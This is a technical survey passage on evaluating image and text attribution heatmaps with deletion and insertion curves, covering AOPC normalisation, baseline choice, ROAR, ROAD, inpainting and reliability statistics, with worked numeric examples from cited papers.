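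The simplest remedy is to rescale the outputs, as Martino and Tschiatschek do for each photograph. *Restricting the Flow* instead rescales using the average outputs for original and fully degraded images over the validation set. This puts networks on a common scale but preserves differences between images. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram* (2022) rescales each recording separately, setting the original output to 1 and the fully perturbed output to 0.

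Scores can also differ between classes for the same network. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) proposes a class-adjusted degradation score, which accounts for both the overall score and its consistency across classes. With two classes, inconsistency is the absolute difference between their scores. One plausible cause of such differences is that an emptied input still resembles one of the classes, so the output for that class never falls far.

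Rescaling the end points isn't enough, as Edin and colleagues show with two linear models. Each takes four features, all equal to 1 in the example, and replaces a removed feature with 0:

- Model 1: 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄
- Model 2: 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

Both models' outputs start at 1 and end at 0, and each model's weights explain it perfectly. Removing features in order of weight, largest first, lowers Model 1's output by a running total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, for an AOPC of 0.75. For Model 2, the totals are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, and the AOPC is 0.90. Model 2's explanation scores better only because the model relies mostly on one feature. The area between the MoRF and LeRF curves is 0.25 for Model 1 and 0.55 for Model 2, so it has the same problem.

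Interactions between features also change the limits. Edin and colleagues compare a model that needs only one of two features with a model that needs both. The best possible AOPC is 0.925 for the model that needs both and 0.6 for the model that needs only one, because removing one feature of a pair doesn't change that model's output.

They therefore measure each score against the best and worst that any ordering could achieve for that model and input:

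normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible AOPC) / (highest possible AOPC − lowest possible AOPC)

Both perfect explanations now score 1. Normalisation matters more for imperfect ones. If a heatmap for Model 2 swaps the two most important features, its drops are 0.2, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, and its raw AOPC is 0.775, higher than the 0.75 of the perfect heatmap for Model 1. After normalisation, the flawed heatmap scores 0.77 and the perfect one scores 1.

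Edin and colleagues found that the limits also vary widely in practice across twelve language models fine-tuned to classify text. For one dataset, the highest possible AOPC averaged 0.3 on one model and 0.8 on another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect on the first and poor on the second. Normalisation changed which models appeared to have the most faithful explanations. Edin and colleagues also counted eleven studies at leading machine learning venues that compared raw AOPC across models.

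The limits are hard to find. An exact search tries every ordering, and a 12-word text has 479 million of them. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds orderings one word at a time and keeps the best few. Keeping five was enough on most of their datasets, but one dataset required 1,000. Images are harder still, since a 224 by 224 pixel photograph cut into 8 by 8 pixel tiles has 784 of them, and even a search that keeps one ordering takes about 300,000 classifier runs for each limit. An approximate search may also miss the true limits, in which case a heatmap can score above 1 or below 0.

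Like simple rescaling, normalisation can't reorder explanations of one input to one model, but it can reorder averages over many inputs.

### Regression, signed outputs, detectors and text

In regression, the output is a quantity such as a house price. It need not be near zero at either end of the curve, and it may rise and fall along the way. Hama and colleagues change features one at a time from their values at one data point to their values at another, and subtract the area under a straight line between the end points:

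ABC = (h₀ + h₁ + … + hₙ) − (n + 1)(h₀ + hₙ)/2

ABC stands for "area between the curves". For insertion, the features expected to raise the output most go first. For deletion, those expected to lower it most go first, and the sign of ABC is reversed. A random order has an expected ABC of zero if each feature has a separate, additive effect, but not necessarily if features interact. Suppose the output is 1 when both of two features have changed and 0 otherwise. Either order gives the curve 0, 0, 1 and an insertion ABC of −0.5, although neither order is wrong. The deletion ABC is 0.5, so the two add up to zero. Hama and colleagues prove that the expected sum under random ordering is zero whatever the interactions. In their test on house prices in Bangalore, they sought to pair each house with one that was similar, to limit unrealistic mixtures of the two, but had a very different predicted price.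 Over this and a physics dataset, Kernel SHAP, which estimates each feature's average contribution over many combinations of features, gave the best rankings overall. Integrated gradients, a much faster method, was nearly as good.

Some classifiers return a single signed number, with a positive value for one class and a negative value for the other. Removing the evidence for a negative decision raises the output, so ordinary AOPC counts a successful explanation as a failure. Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues (2026), in *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses*, multiply by the sign of the original output:

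adapted AOPC = sign(h₀) × [(h₀ − h₁) + … + (h₀ − hₙ)] / (n + 1)

They also rank by relevance times that sign, so that they remove the evidence for the actual decision first. If the output moves from −2 to −0.5, the term is 1.5 rather than −1.5. Their network used brain recordings (EEG) to infer which fist, left or right, a person was closing or imagining closing. Over ten removed electrodes and 596 test samples, relevance propagation scored 0.804, gradient times input 0.340 and a random order 0.052. The scores are in logits and come only from the best-performing of five training runs.

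An object detector returns many candidate boxes, each with its own class probabilities, so no single output belongs to the object being explained. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, compare every box found in the altered image with the original detection and record the highest similarity:

output = highest value of (box overlap × class similarity × objectness)

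The similarity score is the product of overlap, class similarity and objectness. Overlap is the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Class similarity is the cosine between their lists of class probabilities, and objectness is the detector's probability that the box contains any object. Values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5 give a score of 0.36. The product is low if any factor is low, so the curve falls whether the detector loses the object's position or its class. On the YOLOv3 detector, the D-RISE method had an insertion area of 0.562, against 0.456 for gradient maps. Its deletion area, where lower is better, was only slightly better, at 0.0440 against 0.0464. D-RISE builds its heatmaps from this same similarity score, whereas the gradient maps explained only a class probability, so the test suits D-RISE better.

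Models that answer questions about images produce a sequence of words. Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2026), in *DEX-AR*, track perplexity, which is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. For an answer of T tokens (words or parts of words),

perplexity = exp[−(log p₁ + … + log p_T) / T]

where each p is the probability of a token given the image and the preceding tokens. They describe their curve as perplexity divided by its value for the intact image, although their printed formula exponentiates both perplexities before dividing. Either way the curve starts at 1, and a higher area is better when the top-ranked pixels go first. They remove up to 90 percent of the pixels, so an alteration with no effect gives an area of 0.9. This helps in reading their results on a set of visual questions. With the model LLaVA-1.5, removing the pixels that DEX-AR ranked highest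 gave 0.93, barely above no effect. Removing the lowest-ranked pixels gave 0.77, which means that the correct answers became more probable on average.

For text, the tester replaces tokens with a mask token or deletes them. AOPC is then usually called comprehensiveness in MoRF order and sufficiency in LeRF order, and lower sufficiency is better. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, also run deletion and insertion with the probability that the predicted label has flipped as the output. This reverses the usual directions, so a high deletion area and a low insertion area are good.

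Their main proposal concerns "soft" tests, which use the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. In these tests, the tester keeps each token at random, with a probability equal to its attribution sᵢ between 0 and 1. If d is the resulting change in the model's next-token probabilities, and d₀ is the change when every token is blanked out, the soft sufficiency score is

Soft-NS = max(0, d₀ − d) / d₀

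and higher is better. An explanation with large attributions keeps more of the text and can score well for that reason alone. On film reviews, Huang and Chan found that random attributions kept 80 tokens on average and scored 0.132. DeepLIFT, an established attribution method, kept 20 and scored 0.087. Random attributions beat all six existing methods in that comparison.

To remove this advantage, Huang and Chan raise every attribution to a power α, chosen so that each explanation keeps the same expected share π of the tokens:

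(s₁^α + s₂^α + … + s_m^α) / m = π

For example, attributions of 0.81, 0.25, 0.16 and 0.04 keep 1.26 of four tokens on average. With α = 0.5 they become 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, which keep two on average, so π is 0.5. The ranking of the tokens stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve.

With this control, random attributions came last on average for sufficiency on both of the main models tested. The control worked less well for the companion score, Soft-NC, which removes tokens with high attributions and divides the change in output by d₀. On Soft-NC, random attributions still beat at least two real methods on each model. Soft-NC can also exceed 1, because removing some tokens may change the output more than blanking out all of them. On one model, scores for a single question-answering dataset ranged from about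 1.6 to 2.4, while nearly all the other scores were below 0.8. Huang and Chan's own attribution method had the best average over the five datasets on that model, but without this dataset it would have come slightly behind DeepLIFT.

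## What takes the place of a removed pixel

Every score described so far depends on removing pixels, but most image classifiers cannot process an image with pixels missing. The tester therefore has to replace the removed pixels with a fill, which researchers call a baseline. According to *A matter of attitude* (2023), the main drawback of the deletion test is that a tester can change a pixel's value but can't delete the pixel.

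Replacing pixels can lower the network's output for two reasons. The image may have lost information the network was using, or it may now be so unlike the training images that the output means little. Only the first effect should count in a heatmap's favor, but the curve combines both.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be. They replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, and the accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 percent, so the remaining tenth of the pixels held enough information to classify most of the photographs. The original network failed because it had not been trained on such images. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning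 Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) compares zero and random noise as baselines and also finds that both causes contribute to the drop.

### Rankings under eleven baselines

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested how much the choice matters. They computed deletion scores for more than 15 heatmap methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using a ResNet50, and repeated the test with different baselines. There were 11 in all:

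- five flat colours: zero, a random colour, the mean and the median colour of the whole collection, and the mean colour of the photograph itself
- two kinds of random noise, uniform and normal
- two shuffles, which move pixels around the whole image or within a small area
- two scrambles of the image's frequencies, one affecting the strength of the waves that make up the image and the other their positions

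The deletion ranking of the methods changed greatly from one baseline to another, so a researcher who wanted a particular method to do well could look for a baseline that suited it. The insertion ranking hardly changed. On a vision transformer, the deletion ranking was just as unstable, and the insertion ranking was slightly unstable.

Picard and colleagues don't count the stable insertion ranking in the metric's favor. At each step, they measured the image's distance from the training set by comparing the network's internal features for that image with those for the nearest training image. On average, 80 percent of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, while most of the deletion score came from images close to the training set. Their explanation is that insertion starts from an image that is entirely fill, so it favors the heatmap that makes the image resemble the training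 images soonest, and the choice of fill has little effect on that.

Part of this contrast follows from the shapes of the curves. With a good heatmap, most of the deletion area comes from steps where the image is nearly intact, while the insertion curve gains area when the image is still mostly fill. In the four-pixel example, steps where fill covers at least half the image supply 21 percent of the better heatmap's deletion area and 39 percent of its insertion area. But deletion rankings can depend on these strange images much more than deletion areas do, because a ranking depends on the gaps between heatmaps. In the example, the same steps supply 47 percent of the gap between the two deletion areas.

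### The linear model with two pixels

Picard and colleagues also prove that the problem doesn't require a deep network. It occurs even in a linear model with two pixels, A and B. If the output is 4A + 2B and the image has A = 0.2 and B = 0.8, then A contributes 0.8 and B contributes 1.6, for an output of 2.4.

The plain gradient heatmap scores each pixel by its weight, 4 for A and 2 for B, so it ranks A first. Gradient times input scores each pixel by its weight times its value, 0.8 for A and 1.6 for B, so it ranks B first. For a linear model, most common methods produce one of these two rankings. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, gives the same ranking as the plain gradient. RISE, occlusion and integrated gradients give the same ranking as gradient times input if they also use zero as their reference.

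Setting a pixel to zero lowers the output by the pixel's weight times its value. Removing the pixels with the largest products first gives the lowest deletion area. Gradient times input ranks pixels in this order, so it scores best, with an area of 1.0 against 1.4.

If the tester adds random noise to a pixel instead of replacing it, the average change in the output is the pixel's weight times the average of the noise. The pixel's own value does not affect this change, so the best order depends only on the weights.

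| Baseline | Average outputs, A first | Average outputs, B first | Area, A first | Area, B first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2.4, 1.6, 0 | 2.4, 0.8, 0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Added noise between −1 and 0 | 2.4, 0.4, −0.6 | 2.4, 1.4, −0.6 | 0.65 | 1.15 |
| Added noise between 0 and 1 | 2.4, 4.4, 5.4 | 2.4, 3.4, 5.4 | 4.15 | 3.65 |
| Added noise between −0.5 and 0.5 | 2.4, 2.4, 2.4 | 2.4, 2.4, 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

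The appendix of *Back to the Baseline* has a sign error in its proposition about noise between 0 and 1, which states that ranking by weight, largest first, gives the lowest deletion area. Such noise raises the output on average, and removing the largest weights first raises it fastest, so removing the smallest weights first gives the lowest area. The proposition holds for noise that is negative on average. If the noise averages zero, every order ties. The proof for the zero baseline also gives the removed contributions the wrong sign, although its conclusion is correct.

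The main claim still holds after the correction, because the gradient heatmap wins when removed pixels are replaced with noise between −1 and 0 and loses when they are replaced with zero, on the same model and image. Noise between 0 and 1 can also conflict with the zero baseline. If both pixels had the value 0.8, A would be the better pixel to remove first with zero, and B would be better with the noise.

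Both rankings are valid, but they measure different things. Weight times value measures how much a pixel adds to the output compared with a pixel of value zero, and the weight measures how fast the output changes with the pixel. Choosing a baseline means choosing which of these to measure. More generally, replacing a pixel of value x and weight w with a fixed value c lowers the output by w(x − c). With a white baseline, c = 1, and replacing either pixel in the example raises the output. *A matter of attitude* found a similar effect in real networks. A black baseline caused larger drops for maps of the pixels that should be brighter, and a white baseline for maps of the pixels that should be darker.

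### The search for an empty image

Picard and colleagues wanted a baseline to remove information while keeping the image close to the training distribution. They measured the first by how far the network's logits fell as the baseline spread over the image, and the second by the distance to the nearest training image. None of the usual baselines did well on both, and those that removed information more effectively pushed images further out of distribution. The network also gave confident class predictions for several of the baselines when they filled the whole image, so a grey square that looks empty to a person may still count as evidence for some class.

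They therefore construct a separate baseline for each network. A network like ResNet50 turns an image into a list of internal features, and its last layer computes the logits from that list. The method searches for an image whose features are all zero, so that only the last layer's fixed offsets remain. To keep the image from turning into meaningless static, the method works on the waves that make up an image. It holds their strengths r at the average for natural photographs and adjusts only their positions φ:

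minimise ‖f(F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ)))‖² over φ

Here F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels, and f computes the network's features. Picard and colleagues ran this for nine networks and got very different images, which supports their view that no image is empty for every network.

This baseline achieved a better trade-off than the other 11, but the comparison favours it, because features near zero lead almost directly to low logits and also limit the distance to the nearest training image. The optimisation makes the whole image neutral, but a patch of it may not be neutral when placed in the middle of a zebra. The better trade-off is also not yet evidence of a better test, because the paper reports no experiment comparing the resulting rankings with a known correct ranking.

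### Retraining after removal

A different remedy is to change the network so that damaged images are no longer strange to it. Hooker and colleagues proposed this under the name ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test photograph.
2. In each photograph, replace a fixed share of the pixels, starting from the top of the ranking, with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the damaged training photographs.
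4. Measure its accuracy on the damaged test photographs. Lower accuracy means a better heatmap method.

They did this for 18 methods on three collections of photographs. They removed five different shares of the pixels, from 10 to 90 percent, and trained five networks for each combination of method, collection and share, or about 1,350 networks in total. Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking of the pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the heatmaps of 15 noisy copies of a photograph, did far better.

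ROAR tests a different network from the one that the heatmaps explain. Hooker and colleagues accept this, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original network too. They support the method with an artificial dataset in which only four of 16 features carry information about the label. They removed the features in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the bad ranking look good, but with retraining it held until all 12 uninformative features were gone.

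This example is less favourable to ROAR than it seems. All 16 features share a common source of noise, and a least-squares model can use the 12 uninformative ones to cancel the noise in the other four. For example, if feature 1 is signal plus noise and feature 2 is the noise alone, the model subtracts the second from the first. Feature 2 carries no information about the label by itself, yet the model depends on it, and the output gets worse without it. At least part of the drop without retraining was therefore genuine. ROAR measures how much information about the label remains in the images, which can differ from what the existing network uses. Redundancy causes a related error. If the zebra's head and flank are each enough to identify it, removing the flank doesn't reduce a retrained network's accuracy, even if the original network used only the flank.

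Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another problem, which retraining creates. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good heatmap marks the object, and the tester covers it with grey. The retrained network can tell the side from the position of the grey patch, so its accuracy stays high and the good heatmap scores badly. To test how much this matters in practice, Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the positions of the removed pixels. For one heatmap method, it reached almost 80 percent accuracy, against 85 percent for a network trained on the full images.

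### Filling holes from their surroundings

Rong and colleagues' own test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the holes hard to find. It sets each removed pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

new value = (sum of the 4 direct neighbours)/6 + (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours)/12

If the direct neighbours are 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3 and the diagonal ones are all 0.3, the new value is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, their equations include each other's unknown values, so ROAD solves the equations together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't recognise the filled pixels by their smoothness. Rong and colleagues trained a second network to spot filled pixels. It was almost never wrong when the fill was a fixed colour, but was wrong far more often with ROAD's fill.

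The ROAD paper compared eight heatmap methods on CIFAR-10. When removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, the ranking from removing the most relevant pixels first had almost no correlation with the ranking from removing the least relevant first (−0.01 with retraining and 0.01 without). With ROAD's fill, the rank correlation rose to 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without. Rankings with and without retraining also became similar, with a correlation of 0.84 for the most-relevant-first order and 0.94 for the reverse. ROAD therefore skips retraining, and it evaluated one heatmap method in 33 seconds, while ROAR took 3,903.

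The agreement is an improvement, but two tests can agree and still share an error. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, looked for such an error by blurring heatmaps before scoring them. The blur ignores both the network and the photograph, so it can't add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81.

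This result alone doesn't show that the tests are flawed. Blurring a noisy heatmap adds no information, but it may make the heatmap more accurate, just as smoothing noisy temperature readings usually brings each one closer to the true value. Song and colleagues' experiment with random removal is stronger evidence against the tests. They retrained networks on photographs of birds with half the pixels removed, either at scattered random positions or as one random rectangle. Accuracy was 71 percent with scattered pixels and 28 percent with the rectangle. Neither pattern depended on the network, so the rectangle's better ROAR score came from the shape of the removed area.

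Inpainting programs fill a hole with a plausible continuation of the photograph. ROAD's averaging is a very simple form of inpainting. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review, used a basic inpainting algorithm to run the deletion test on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The curve for integrated gradients fell by far the fastest at first, then stalled. The review attributes this to adversarial examples, which the other two methods tested did not produce. Natural-looking fill thus did not prevent the network from reacting to small, unnatural changes.

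Diffusion models, which many image-generation programs use, produce much more convincing patches. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) compared five baselines by removing regions in random order and measuring how much of the original class's probability remained. Diffusion inpainting preserved it best. Patches from other photographs did badly, even though they were pieces of real images, because they didn't match the rest of the image. The results also depended on how the network was trained. Of two ResNet50s, only the one trained with a more elaborate procedure kept recognising images full of mean-coloured patches.

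A high surviving probability, which Blücher and colleagues treat as a sign that a baseline is reliable, can equally mean that the baseline has removed nothing. Putting the original pixels back would give the highest possible value. They have better evidence from a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches and can work with some of them left out. Diffusion inpainting had much the same effect on this network's output and internal activations as leaving the patches out.

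Picard and colleagues argue against inpainting with the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful heatmap ranks the snow first, so the tester removes it. The inpainting program then fills the gap with new snow to match the surrounding winter scene. The classifier's output stays high, and the faithful heatmap fails the test. Removing the dog instead would only add more snow. Inpainting measures what a region adds to the rest of the picture, and here the snow adds nothing because the rest already implies it. That is a legitimate thing to measure, but a tester who wants to detect a classifier's reliance on the background needs a different measurement.

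### Fine-tuning the network once

Like ROAR, two later methods train on images with pixels removed, but they choose the pixels at random. The pattern of removed pixels then contains no information about the class, and one network can be used to test every heatmap method.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, divide each image into 16 patches and continue training the network with one random patch blanked out in half of the images. They then blank out each patch in turn, record how far the class's logit drops, and compute the rank correlation between these drops and the heatmap's total for each patch. The extra training changes the network only a little. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.1 to 76.9 percent, and its probabilities for the correct class moved by 0.049 on average, compared with a difference of 0.133 between the original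 ResNet-50 and VGG-16.

With this procedure, the choice of baseline hardly affected the ranking of heatmap methods. The ranking with a zero baseline correlated at 0.99 with the ranking for random noise and at 0.96 with the ranking for a blur. Some of this stability may come from removing only one patch, since the image never gets very strange. Removing one patch at a time also limits the test, because a network that needs only one of two patches keeps its output when either is missing, so both seem unimportant. The score also ignores any detail smaller than a patch.

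Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, fine-tune with random masks and then remove random portions of the top-ranked region, never exceeding the amount of damage that the network saw in training. They checked their test against heatmaps whose correct order they knew. They took a heatmap, made five increasingly noisy versions of it, and asked whether each test ranked the six from cleanest to noisiest. On a scale where 1 is the correct order and −1 the exact reverse, these were the results for removing the most important pixels of CIFAR-100 images:

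| Original heatmap | Plain removal | ROAR | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | 0.60 |

For Grad-CAM, plain removal and ROAR both ranked the noisy heatmaps above the clean one. Grad-CAM heatmaps are smooth, so this is the opposite of the bias toward blur that Song and colleagues found, and ROAR evidently has more than one bias. When the tester removed the least important pixels instead, all the tests got the order right. The experiment assumes that more noise always makes a heatmap less faithful, which seems safe for large amounts of noise. But the experiment only shows that F-Fidelity can detect a spoiled heatmap, which is easier than telling two good ones apart.

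### Symmetric relevance gain

Blücher and colleagues instead keep both the network and the baseline as they are. They built 40 versions of the test by combining five baselines, four region sizes and two ResNet50s, and used each to rank a handful of standard heatmap methods on 100 ImageNet photographs. The 40 versions produced 17 different rankings when the most relevant regions were removed first, and 23 when the least relevant were removed first.

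They traced much of the disagreement to the area R that a random order achieves. With a harsh baseline, even random removal destroys the output quickly, and R is close to 0. A most-relevant-first curve can hardly fall faster, so that test has little room to separate good heatmaps from bad ones, while the least-relevant-first test has plenty. With a mild baseline, R is close to 1 and the situation is reversed. Measured as an improvement over the random order, the most that a heatmap can gain is R in the first test and 1 − R in the second. These limits always add up to 1, so Blücher and colleagues add the two gains:

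symmetric relevance gain = (R − MoRF area) + (LeRF area − R) = LeRF area − MoRF area

The two gains are R minus the MoRF area and the LeRF area minus R. Adding them cancels R and leaves the degradation score, which is the LeRF area minus the MoRF area. Suppose a mild baseline gives R = 0.7, a MoRF area of 0.4 and a LeRF area of 0.8. The gains are then 0.3 and 0.1. If a harsh baseline gives R = 0.2, a MoRF area of 0.1 and a LeRF area of 0.5, the gains are 0.1 and 0.3. Each one-sided gain changes a lot between the baselines, but their sum, the symmetric gain, is 0.4 both times.

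With this score, the 40 versions produced 7 different rankings, which disagreed only about neighbouring and low-ranked methods. The variance of relevance propagation's score across the 40 versions was 0.0005, against 0.011 and 0.013 for the one-sided gains. The baseline still had some influence. Shapley values, the averages that Kernel SHAP estimates, also need a baseline. They scored 0.47 with the same inpainting as the test and 0.40 with the mean colour, both higher than relevance propagation's 0.35.

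Picard and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 heatmap methods and 10 baselines on a ResNet50, and found that the rankings still changed with the baseline. They suggest that Blücher and colleagues had tested too few baselines that remove information thoroughly. The two experiments also differ in that Picard and colleagues define their scores on the logit and Blücher and colleagues on the probability. Picard and colleagues show the instability in a plot of ranks and give no number to compare with the drop from 17 and 23 rankings to 7. Symmetric relevance gain may well be steadier than either one-sided score but still too unsteady to settle which method is best.

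The two-pixel model shows that the gain, the LeRF area minus the MoRF area, can't be steady across baselines in general. With zero as the baseline, gradient times input has a MoRF area of 1.0 and a LeRF area of 1.4, for a gain of 0.4, while the plain gradient has a gain of −0.4. With added noise between −1 and 0, the plain gradient has a gain of 0.5 and gradient times input has a gain of −0.5. Subtracting one curve from the other cancels a baseline's overall harshness, but it doesn't correct for the fact that which pixel matters more depends on the baseline here.

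## Whether a better area means a more faithful explanation

When a paper offers a better area as evidence of a more faithful heatmap, it relies on an argument with three steps:

1. If the classifier's output depends on a pixel, removing the pixel changes the output.
2. The heatmap's ranking states which pixels the output depends on most.
3. So, of two heatmaps, the one whose ranking moves the output faster has the truer ranking.

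The fill weakens this argument, because the output can also change simply because the damaged image is unlike the network's training images. Even if removing a pixel took away only its information, the argument would be valid for some classifiers but not others.

### Where the argument holds

The argument is valid when each pixel contributes separately to the output. Hama and colleagues study additive models, in which removing a pixel changes the output by the same amount whatever else is missing. Removing the pixels with the largest contributions first gives the lowest possible output at every step of the deletion curve, and restoring them first gives the highest possible output at every step of the insertion curve. Ranking pixels by contribution therefore gives the best area on both curves. The same holds for any increasing function of an additive model, such as logistic regression, because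 the lowest sum also gives the lowest probability.

*AttributionLab* (2023) supports this with networks designed so that the correct attributions are known in advance. Insertion and deletion areas ranked heatmap methods in nearly the same order as direct comparison with those attributions. In that experiment, the ideal insertion curve climbs in a straight line until all the relevant pixels are back, and then stays at 1. If a tenth of the pixels are relevant, a perfect heatmap scores 0.95 on insertion and 0.05 on deletion. The climb is straight when pixels contribute separately and equally, so the experiment confirms the scores in a case where they should already work well mathematically.

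### Two pairs of pixels

Now take an image with four pixels and a classifier that outputs 1 if pixels a and b are both present, or if c and d are both present, and 0 otherwise. Wang, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretations*, discuss the same logical statement and point out that none of its four conditions is necessary or sufficient by itself. With an all-zero fill for both tests, two rankings give these results:

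| Ranking | Insertion curve | Insertion area | Deletion curve | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.625 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.625 |
| a, c, b, d | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.375 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.375 |

The ranking a, b, c, d scores better on insertion because it completes a pair after two pixels, while a, c, b, d scores better on deletion because it breaks both pairs after two pixels. Insertion minus deletion is 0 for all 24 possible rankings, so combining the tests this way doesn't distinguish them.

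All three steps of the argument fail here. Removing any one pixel leaves the output at 1, although the classifier uses all four. A ranking can't capture what the output depends on, because the four pixels play identical roles and what matters is which ones belong together. A fair heatmap gives all four the same value, so its area depends on how the software breaks ties. Eight of the 24 rankings score like a, b, c, d and the other 16 score like a, c, b, d. Finally, a different ranking has the steeper curve in each test, so steepness can't identify the more faithful one.

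### Sufficiency and necessity

Wang and colleagues describe the difference in terms of sufficiency and necessity. A ranking has a better sufficiency order if fewer of its top pixels are enough to produce the classification on their own. It has a better necessity order if removing fewer of its top pixels destroys the classification. Insertion measures something close to sufficiency order, and deletion measures something close to necessity order. The ranking a, b, c, d needs two pixels to produce the output and three removals to destroy it, while a, c, b, d needs three pixels and two removals.

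The smallest sufficient sets in the example are {a, b} and {c, d}. The smallest sets whose removal destroys the output are {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c} and {b, d}. Every set in one list shares at least one pixel with every set in the other. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) shows that this relation holds in general, and *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) uses it to connect "sufficient reasons" with "necessary reasons". Either complete list can therefore be worked out from the other. A heatmap gives only a single ordering of the pixels, which provides neither list, and an ordering that completes one sufficient set early may be slow to remove a pixel from each of the others.

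In another example from Wang and colleagues, three pixels are all switched on and the model outputs the larger of pixels 1 and 2, so pixel 3 is irrelevant.

| Ranking | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

The deletion area doesn't distinguish between the first two rankings, although one puts the irrelevant pixel on top, and the insertion area doesn't distinguish between the last two, although one puts the irrelevant pixel above pixel 2. Only the last ranking does well on both tests, so running both helps here. On real image classifiers, Wang and colleagues found that some heatmap methods did better on necessity and others on sufficiency, and that no method was always best on both.

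### How reliable the scores are from image to image

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested whether the scores give consistent results, as psychologists do with questionnaires. They regard consistency as a requirement for any valid measure. They could not test whether a score measures faithfulness, because nobody knows the correct heatmap for a trained network.

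They trained one network on CIFAR-10 and used all 10,000 test images to compare four heatmap methods: sensitivity analysis, gradient times input, deep Taylor decomposition and DeepSHAP. As a control they added a Sobel edge detector, which marks the outlines in a photograph and does not use the network. They computed AOPC over the first 100 pixels removed, about a tenth of each image, in both the most-relevant-first (MoRF) and least-relevant-first (LeRF) orders. A third score, faithfulness, is the correlation between each pixel's value in the heatmap and the drop in output when that pixel alone is removed. They replaced removed pixels with either the mean colour or random colours.

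Their main statistic treats each image as a judge who ranks the heatmap methods:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement between images) / (disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means every image yields the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings agree no more than random ones would. Values below 0.65 commonly count as unreliable.

| Score | Mean colour, with edge detector | Random colours, with edge detector | Mean colour, without | Random colours, without |
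|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most relevant first | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least relevant first | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Single-pixel faithfulness | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The highest value, 0.48, owes something to the edge detector, which finished near the bottom on most images.

When agreement between images is low, a method with the better average score over 10,000 images may not have the better heatmap for the next one. Low agreement doesn't prove that the score is noisy. The best heatmap method may really differ between images, with one working well on a frog and another on a truck, and an accurate score would then also produce a low α. The averages can also still be precise, as Tomsett and colleagues' very narrow confidence intervals for the mean AOPC show.

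The average rankings depended on the removal order. In MoRF order, gradient times input came first with the mean colour and DeepSHAP with random colours. In LeRF order, gradient times input came last, and the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best. The edge detector ignores the network, so its heatmap could be faithful only by luck, and LeRF AOPC was evidently measuring something besides faithfulness.

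Tomsett and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is that edge-like maps give low values to large areas of flat colour, and replacing those areas with the mean colour removes little information. The second is that gradient times input and DeepSHAP produce negative values, and the LeRF test removes the most negative pixels first rather than those near zero. On most images, both methods did worse in this test than a random order. They did better than random on the 1,600 images where the network's confidence was at most 0.8. This fits the second cause, because removing evidence against a class can hardly raise a probability already above 0.99.

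They also found that, across images, AOPC in MoRF order correlated positively with AOPC in LeRF order for every method, from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for DeepSHAP. High values are good in MoRF order and bad in LeRF order, so the two scores appear to disagree, though some of this could come from the images. If the network's output for an image is easily disrupted, it falls whichever pixels are removed first, and both values rise. Consistent with this, the MoRF scores of different heatmap methods rose and fell together across images, with average correlations of 0.47 to 0.67, so the image itself accounted for a good part of each score.

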